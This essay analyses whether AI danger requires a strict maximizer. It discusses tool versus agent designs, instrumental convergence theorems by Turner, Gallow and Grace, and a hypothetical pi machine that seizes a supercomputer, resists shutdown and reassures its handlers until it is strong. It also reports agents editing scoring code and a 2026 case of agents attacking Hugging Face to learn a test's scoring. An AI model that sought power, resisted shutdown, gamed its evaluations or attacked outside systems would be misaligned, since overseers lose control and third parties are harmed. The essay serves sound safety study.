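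In the essay, somebody also has to run the code, so one sceptical user is enough to stop everything. The author grants that an agent determined to get its code run would be harder to refuse. In an agent loop, the software runs the model's commands, and its settings determine whether it asks a person first.

The later steps, in which copies multiply and compete, have the least support. The author describes how they could follow from one another but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Agents do use things that nobody meant them to have. The ones METR tested edited scoring code and obtained stored answers, and a command in a typing history is a similar opportunity. But METR's agents were working towards a scored result, probably after training that rewarded such results, so they are weak evidence about a model that merely gives good answers.

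The author also imagines the user forbidding the model to call itself. The model then advises the user to get a different model and supplies the request to type into it. This is similar to how the cancer machine gets around a ban on reprogramming itself by making a copy.

One commenter objected that the essay presents a high-level intuition as an argument. The commenter read it as claiming that how agentic a system is has nothing to do with how powerfully it optimises. They thought this was clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms, and plausible only at a level of abstraction too high to be useful. The essay's conclusion does depend on the terms "optimality" and "agent", and it defines neither.

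One possible definition of optimality is selection pressure, measured in bits. Buying paperclips online takes almost no bits, while a highly optimised answer takes many. Under this definition, the claim is that answers requiring many bits tend to be dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that an atomically precise measurement of a piece of wood is extremely optimised but is only a number on paper, although a machine capable of making it might be dangerous. The reply was that a measurement is safe because it comes from a very narrow range of possible answers, and that optimal answers from a broad range are the dangerous ones.

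With that amendment, the argument is much more reasonable but less distinctive. Like the cancer story, it depends mainly on how long and broad the list of candidates is. The essay adds that a model can answer with a program that itself searches, so the list should include programs whenever somebody is willing to run them.

### From tool to agent

Keeping people in charge of execution would remove much of this danger. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work the way Google Maps does. The program scores several routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. In his terms, a tool works out which action would score highest and shows it to a person, while an agent also carries out the action, so the two differ only in the last of the five parts.

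Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement won't last, partly for economic reasons. If a person takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. Similarly, suppose an agent writes a software change in one minute and a person reviews it in nine. Making the agent ten times faster saves 9% of the total time, while dropping the review saves 90%, and the review's share of the time grows as the agent gets faster.

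Keeping people in the loop may not add much. In "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. People also check a tool less when they trust it, and its summary of a plan may leave out the drawback that would have made them reject it.

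Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster. A system that can act can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its results can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and just report. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so an agent that outperforms a tool on average may still do far more harm in the worst case.

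Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and unusual situations could slow the change. Commercial development so far fits the prediction, because companies now train and sell models for agent work. The argument needs only customers who want the task done and competitors who will do it, although the essay's title suggests that tools have ambitions.

The same model can serve as a tool or as an agent, depending on the software around it, so the parts of a search belong to the whole system rather than to the model alone. The ratings below are rough judgments about typical systems.

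| Part of a search | Plain language model, answering in one go | Reasoning model, writing out its working | Model in an agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Weak: possible next words, and perhaps a few continuations held internally | Moderate: a series of approaches, or many whole answers if software samples them | Strong: any commands its tools accept, with new ideas prompted by earlier results |
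| Predictions | Weak: implicit in the network | Moderate: worked out in text, reliable where the model can calculate | Strong where it can run a test and see what happens, otherwise moderate |
| Score | Weak: the probability of the next word, which doesn't measure results | Moderate: a check such as "equals 24", or the model's opinion of its own work | Varies: strong with an automatic test, moderate without one |
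| Rule of choice | Weak: usually draws one of the likelier words | Moderate: usually keeps the first answer that passes, and takes the maximum only if software ranks samples | Moderate: usually keeps trying until a check passes or time runs out |
| Execution | Absent: a person has to act on the answer | Absent: a person has to act on the answer | Strong: the software carries out the model's commands |

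## Whether the paperclip maximizer's conduct requires a maximizer

The paperclip maximizer never has enough paperclips, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. An agent loop, by contrast, usually stops when a check passes or time runs out. Some parts of the reasoning behind the story also apply to systems that never look for the best option, although people often attribute the machine's behavior to its being a maximizer, as its name suggests.

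The argument assumes that the machine's goal is open-ended, so an extra paperclip always counts in a plan's favour. The machine ranks plans by their expected number of paperclips. Metal, factories, computing power and freedom from interference all raise that number, and they would help with most other goals too. A machine with almost any goal would therefore seek them as instrumental subgoals and come into conflict with people who need the same things. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) illustrates the conflict with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they are probably rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

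### A month's gamble on a faster computer

The pi machine in Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* can find a trillion digits in its year, or spend a month trying to seize TaihuLight, the faster supercomputer. Success yields 183.3 trillion digits, and a failure that costs only the month leaves 0.917 trillion. With a chance p of success, the attempt has the higher expected total when

p × 183.3 + (1 − p) × 0.917 > 1

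If the owners respond to a failed attempt by switching the machine off, the second term disappears.

The table gives the lowest chance of success that justifies the attempt, for this goal and three others. In every row the machine is a strict maximizer, and only its goal differs.

| Goal for the year | Chance of success needed if failure costs a month | Chance needed if failure means shutdown |
|---|---|---|
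| As many digits as possible | 0.046% | 0.55% |
| As many as possible, but none beyond two trillion count | 7.7% | 50% |
| At least two trillion digits | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |
| The first hundred digits | No gain at any chance | No gain at any chance |

At its normal speed, the machine finds a hundred digits in about three thousandths of a second, so it has no use for the supercomputer. A cap of two trillion digits still gives it some reason to seize the supercomputer but makes it far more cautious, because the payoff is no longer large enough to justify an attempt that is very unlikely to succeed. The goal of at least two trillion digits is also bounded, yet it is the most dangerous in the table, because the machine can't reach it alone and so loses nothing by trying to seize the supercomputer. A bounded goal therefore helps only if the machine can reach it by ordinary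 means.

The goal of finding a hundred digits within a year doesn't give a machine a reason to leave other people's computers alone. With all year to finish, it gets the same score whether or not it first seizes the TaihuLight supercomputer, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties.

An open-ended goal has no natural stopping point after the first supercomputer. Alexander adds that it would be better still for the machine to control every computer in the world, and then human civilization, so that people could build more computers. If a prize is a hundred times larger, the machine will accept a chance of success about a hundredth as large.

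The machine would also resist being switched off, since it could then find no more digits. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off today, and that preventing this would take a day. It would lose about 0.3% of the year's digits to avoid a 10% chance of losing nearly all of them. If it only had to find a hundred digits, it would not have this reason to resist, because it would finish before anyone could switch it off.

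By the same arithmetic, good behaviour is sometimes the better choice. If a weak machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seizing the supercomputer, and its owners would shut it down after a failure, trying yields an expected total of only 0.18 trillion digits. Alexander suggests that such a machine might calculate quietly and reassure its handlers until it was strong enough to succeed. To do this, the machine would need a goal that extends beyond its present task and some expectation of becoming stronger.

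A machine that isn't a maximizer could also try to steal the supercomputer. Suppose it accepts the first plan that it expects to yield at least half a trillion digits. Calculating without the supercomputer passes this test. So does an attempted theft with a 1% chance of success, because it yields 1.83 trillion digits on average even if failure means shutdown. The machine carries out whichever of these plans it considers first. A quantilizer that started from what ordinary programmers do would rarely attempt the theft, because they rarely do.

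### Where the goal comes from

People disagree about what the paperclip story originally meant, and the disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to rely on bounded goals. In a common retelling, a person asks for as many paperclips as possible and the machine takes the request literally. Critics say this version suggests that the machine, like a genie, would have behaved well if the request had been more precise. They prefer a version in which training happens to give the machine a goal of making paperclips, which it pursues whatever anyone asks for. Alignment researchers often call a badly stated goal outer misalignment, and a goal inside the machine that differs from the stated one inner misalignment.

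Bostrom's 2003 paper doesn't fit either version neatly, because the error is the programmers' own but isn't in the wording of an order.

If the goal comes from an order, a person can limit it by asking for ten paperclips by Friday. If it comes from training, the limit has to be in the goal that training produced. A person may ask for a hundred digits of pi while the machine pursues something with no end point, just as a maze-running agent may pursue red things when its trainers meant it to pursue doors. The last row of the table is therefore not reassuring, because it describes the request rather than the machine's goal.

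### Drives that many goals might share

The general claim about resources and survival goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are "present unless explicitly counteracted". Goal-seeking systems would try to model their own workings and improve themselves. Systems that improve themselves would clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Almost all of them would then protect this function from change and the way they measure it from corruption, though Omohundro discussed some exceptions in which a system would want to change its own utility function. They would also try to avoid harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

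Omohundro starts with a system that seeks goals but need not be a maximizer, and predicts that self-improvement will push it towards maximizing. If he is right, a developer who builds something less single-minded has only postponed the problem. His argument depends heavily on the words "almost all" and "any design", and a verbal argument can't establish how many goals or designs they cover.

The prediction that a system will protect its measure of success also fits poorly with what trained models do. The agents that METR tested in 2025 sometimes edited the code that scored them, which looks like corrupting a measurement. This may not contradict the prediction, because the score belonged to the testers, and a system might tamper with somebody else's measure of success while protecting its own. But nobody has shown that those agents had a measure of their own.

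### What the theorems prove

Alex Turner, the critic of designs that reward high ratings, had earlier tried to formalize the general claim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a finite set of states, such as the positions in a video game. The agent sees the current state and takes an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The paper examines what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

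They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V*(s, R) is the most reward an agent can expect if it starts from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Power measures how well an agent could do if it did not yet know its goal. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine such options, power is 0.9.

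The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose Pac-Man can end by running into a ghost, reaching a cherry or reaching an apple, and the rewards for these are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in only two of the six possible orders. Any reward function that makes death best has a partner, with two rewards swapped, that makes survival best. The theorem extends this to environments in which one set of possible endings contains a copy of another. For most arrangements of the rewards, an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time will end up in the larger set. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so such agents tend to avoid it.

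The result in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies only to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. It also concerns where the agent ends up, which may not determine how it gets there. A robot may pass through a spot where it could idle forever, and in some environments gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. "Most" here gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, although a designer is much more likely to choose some than others. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that avoiding bad forms of power-seeking may still be hard.

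The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will hoard anything, either. If the state with the highest reward is a particular room, an optimal agent goes there and stays, which is consistent with the theorem. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet understand formally when this happens. The paperclip maximizer converts the Earth because its goal always rewards more of something, and most reward functions in the theorem aren't like that.

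### Choosing among outcomes without choosing the best

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the restriction to optimal policies, which had seemed to keep the earlier result from applying to real systems, since none is optimal. The new result covers any procedure whose decisions depend on adjustable settings, such as a reward function, a random seed or a number on a dial.

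Suppose A is a small set of outcomes, such as death, and B is a larger set, such as the cherry and the apple. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of its settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Each setting that favours A then has its own partner that favours B, so settings that favour A can't be in the majority. If n different rearrangements do this without producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

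Maximizers usually have this property when B contains more outcomes, but so do much cruder procedures. A chooser that reads a number from one to six and dies only on a one survives on five of its six settings. One that picks among the three endings at random survives two times in three. A chooser that picks death on every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A system can tend to keep its options open without maximizing anything. The same examples show that "power-seeking" has a weak meaning in this theorem. A random chooser survives more often than it dies because there are more ways to survive, not because it is ambitious. In the pi example, a random chooser might well seize the supercomputer if most of the available plans involved doing so, but it would not keep trying after a failure.

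Whether a system chooses among actions or outcomes makes more difference. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player starts above a ladder and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If only going down avoids death, a system that attaches rewards to the five actions will, under most settings of those rewards, take one of the other four and die. A system that attaches rewards to the states it can reach will, under most settings, go down the ladder, because it can reach many more states by staying alive. Their results are therefore less worrying for systems that choose among actions, though such systems are also less useful. A network that maps situations to actions by habit may belong to either group, depending on how far training has tied its habits to outcomes.

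In the game, this property also depends on the learning method's ability. An early method called DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards the trainers attach to the items. A better method that can explore three more rooms will stay for the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to fetch the sword if the trainers swap the two values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that advanced agents will therefore tend to seek power in the real world.

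In 2022, they explained the lack of danger by saying that agents could not learn such long sequences of actions at all. That reassurance is weaker now that developers train and sell models for long tasks on computers. Their conclusion also relies on an assumption they label as speculation, that different rewards in training would give an agent different internal goals. The theorems don't apply to a system that isn't retargetable, and they give no cause for alarm about a system whose goals match people's interests.

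### A superintelligence with random desires

Turner's two papers count reward functions, while the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the same claim in *Instrumental Divergence* and is much less convinced by it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and who always does what best satisfies them. Sia is a maximizer, and Gallow asks whether that alone makes her likely to seek survival, resources or power.

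Gallow first distinguishes the claim that a resource would be useful to Sia from the claim that it would be rational for her to pursue it, which people tend to conflate. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since he has better uses for the time and would probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind or developing new technology would only delay the delivery.

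Some people reply that acquiring these things would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about Sia's desires, which are supposed to be unknown.

Gallow proves that, in any single decision between two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. With n acts to choose from, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen by Sia, his hypothetical agent, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. These results assume that Sia may care about how things come about as well as how they end. She might, for instance, prefer to keep calculating pi rather than take time out to disempower humanity. Gallow thinks much of the earlier formal work, including Turner's, wrongly leaves this possibility out.

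Gallow does find three ways in which Sia's random desires make some choices more likely than others. She is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. In his example with three acts of differing uncertainty, she picks the most predictable about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. In many decisions she is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them and be certain to choose a. Keeping them allows two possible results and changing them allows one, so if all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

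The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later. If Sia is offered a different one of 100 prizes each day, and taking one ends the game, she takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all the others, which happens about 1% of the time. Pac-Man avoids the ghost for the same reason, so Turner and Gallow agree where their cases overlap. The agreement depends on the agent controlling what happens later. If Pac-Man survived and a coin toss then decided between the cherry and the apple, an agent with random desires would prefer death half the time.

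Gallow warns against confusing this bias with a desire to survive. Sia might face a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia who picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. An option can also be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

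Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains grains of truth but is "mostly false", and that it doesn't show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. This is a strong objection to anyone who reasons from total ignorance of a machine's goals, but a weaker one against the pi machine, whose goal we know. A faster computer is plainly worth having for that goal, and whether the machine should try to get one depends on the downsides of trying and the odds of success, as Gallow says it should.

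People also don't choose machines' goals at random. They often choose goals that reward more money, speed or digits, and resources help far more with these than with a random goal. But many ordinary requests resemble the quart of milk. Gallow thinks it is fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something random, though he sets the objection aside. We can learn little from his results or Turner's about which goals training produces, and he ends by calling for careful empirical work on that question.

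### Systems that only lean towards a goal

Gallow's Sia is perfectly consistent, which no real machine can be. Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without fully maximizing, which covers every goal-directed system that could physically exist. Her examples range from an ordinary thermostat, to an imagined one that also controls the windows, to a system that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. People fall somewhere in between, though she thinks they are already close enough to maximizers to be alarming.

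Towards the weaker end, she imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when its body is in the hallway. Together, the reflexes could reliably tidy a house. But nothing in the machine searches for new ways to tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to take over a cleaning company or become more consistent about tidying. Most arguments that goal-directed machines are dangerous assume a machine that takes every good opportunity to advance its goal, but a machine can promote a goal in many situations without doing that.

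Grace also questions whether self-improvement would turn a pseudo-agent into a maximizer, as Omohundro expects. She accepts that there is some pressure in that direction, but argues that a system with inconsistent preferences may be bad at fixing them. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and lowers their value to match pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and pears to apples, and it values oranges and pears equally, so its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

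Part of Grace's economic argument is out of date. In one of her scenarios from 2022, customers mostly want systems that transform an input in a known way, as early language and image models did, but companies have since made agents a large part of their business. The other part still seems right. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means, and customers probably want the same from software. Buyers would therefore favour moderately goal-directed systems, which do much of what they want without harmful side effects. Grace adds that even this would probably be more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people.

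How much consistency a disaster requires is an empirical question, but a simple calculation suggests why consistency matters. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, and at each step a system continues with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops the plan. It finishes about 12% of the time. If the probability is 0.99, it finishes about 82% of the time. If the plan has 100 steps, a system that continues with probability 0.9 almost never finishes. An erratic system can still do serious damage in one or two steps, such as by deleting a database, but the long campaign in the paperclip story requires a system that keeps returning to the same aim.

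Running a system on the same task many times is a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If it goes wrong in the same direction each time, its failures are coherent and may reflect a goal. If it deletes a file in one run, gives up in another and invents an answer in a third, a hidden goal explains very little. A coherent failure might still come from a simple habit, as when the game-playing agent kept running to the right, so it also helps to change the situation and see whether the system finds a new route to the same result.

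### The attack on Hugging Face

In a recent case, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July 2026. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, seemingly to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

In outline, this looks a lot like the pi machine. The agents had a limited task, and they went after something that belonged to an outside organisation because it might help them do better on that task. Knowing how a test is scored helps with passing almost any test, so it is a good example of an instrumental subgoal. The attack reached much further than the cheating METR saw in 2025, for a similar kind of benefit. This makes it hard to argue that only an ideal maximizer would use drastic means for a trivial end.

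The agents need not have compared possible futures of the world and picked the one with the highest score. They could have arrived at the attack one step at a time, with each step looking like a useful way to find out about the test. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied changed their behaviour according to what they believed a grader would reward, and training could have made the same concern a habit in these agents. METR found that the agents' apparent reason for the attack concerned a test, which is not evidence that they wanted lasting control of Hugging Face, or of anything else, once they had the information.

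About 500 agents did not take part, which is also weak evidence about whether the agents were maximizers. If all 1,200 had been strict maximizers with the same goal, information and opportunity, nearly all should have made the same choice. The 58% participation rate suggests a strong tendency that depended on circumstances, perhaps on what each agent had come across by then, though some agents may never have had the chance to join. To separate these explanations, someone would have to put copies of one agent in identical situations and count how many attack.

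Erratic behavior is somewhat reassuring in a single agent, because the agent will probably abandon a long plan before finishing it. It is much less reassuring when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 12% chance of completing a 20-step plan, about 144 of them would complete it.
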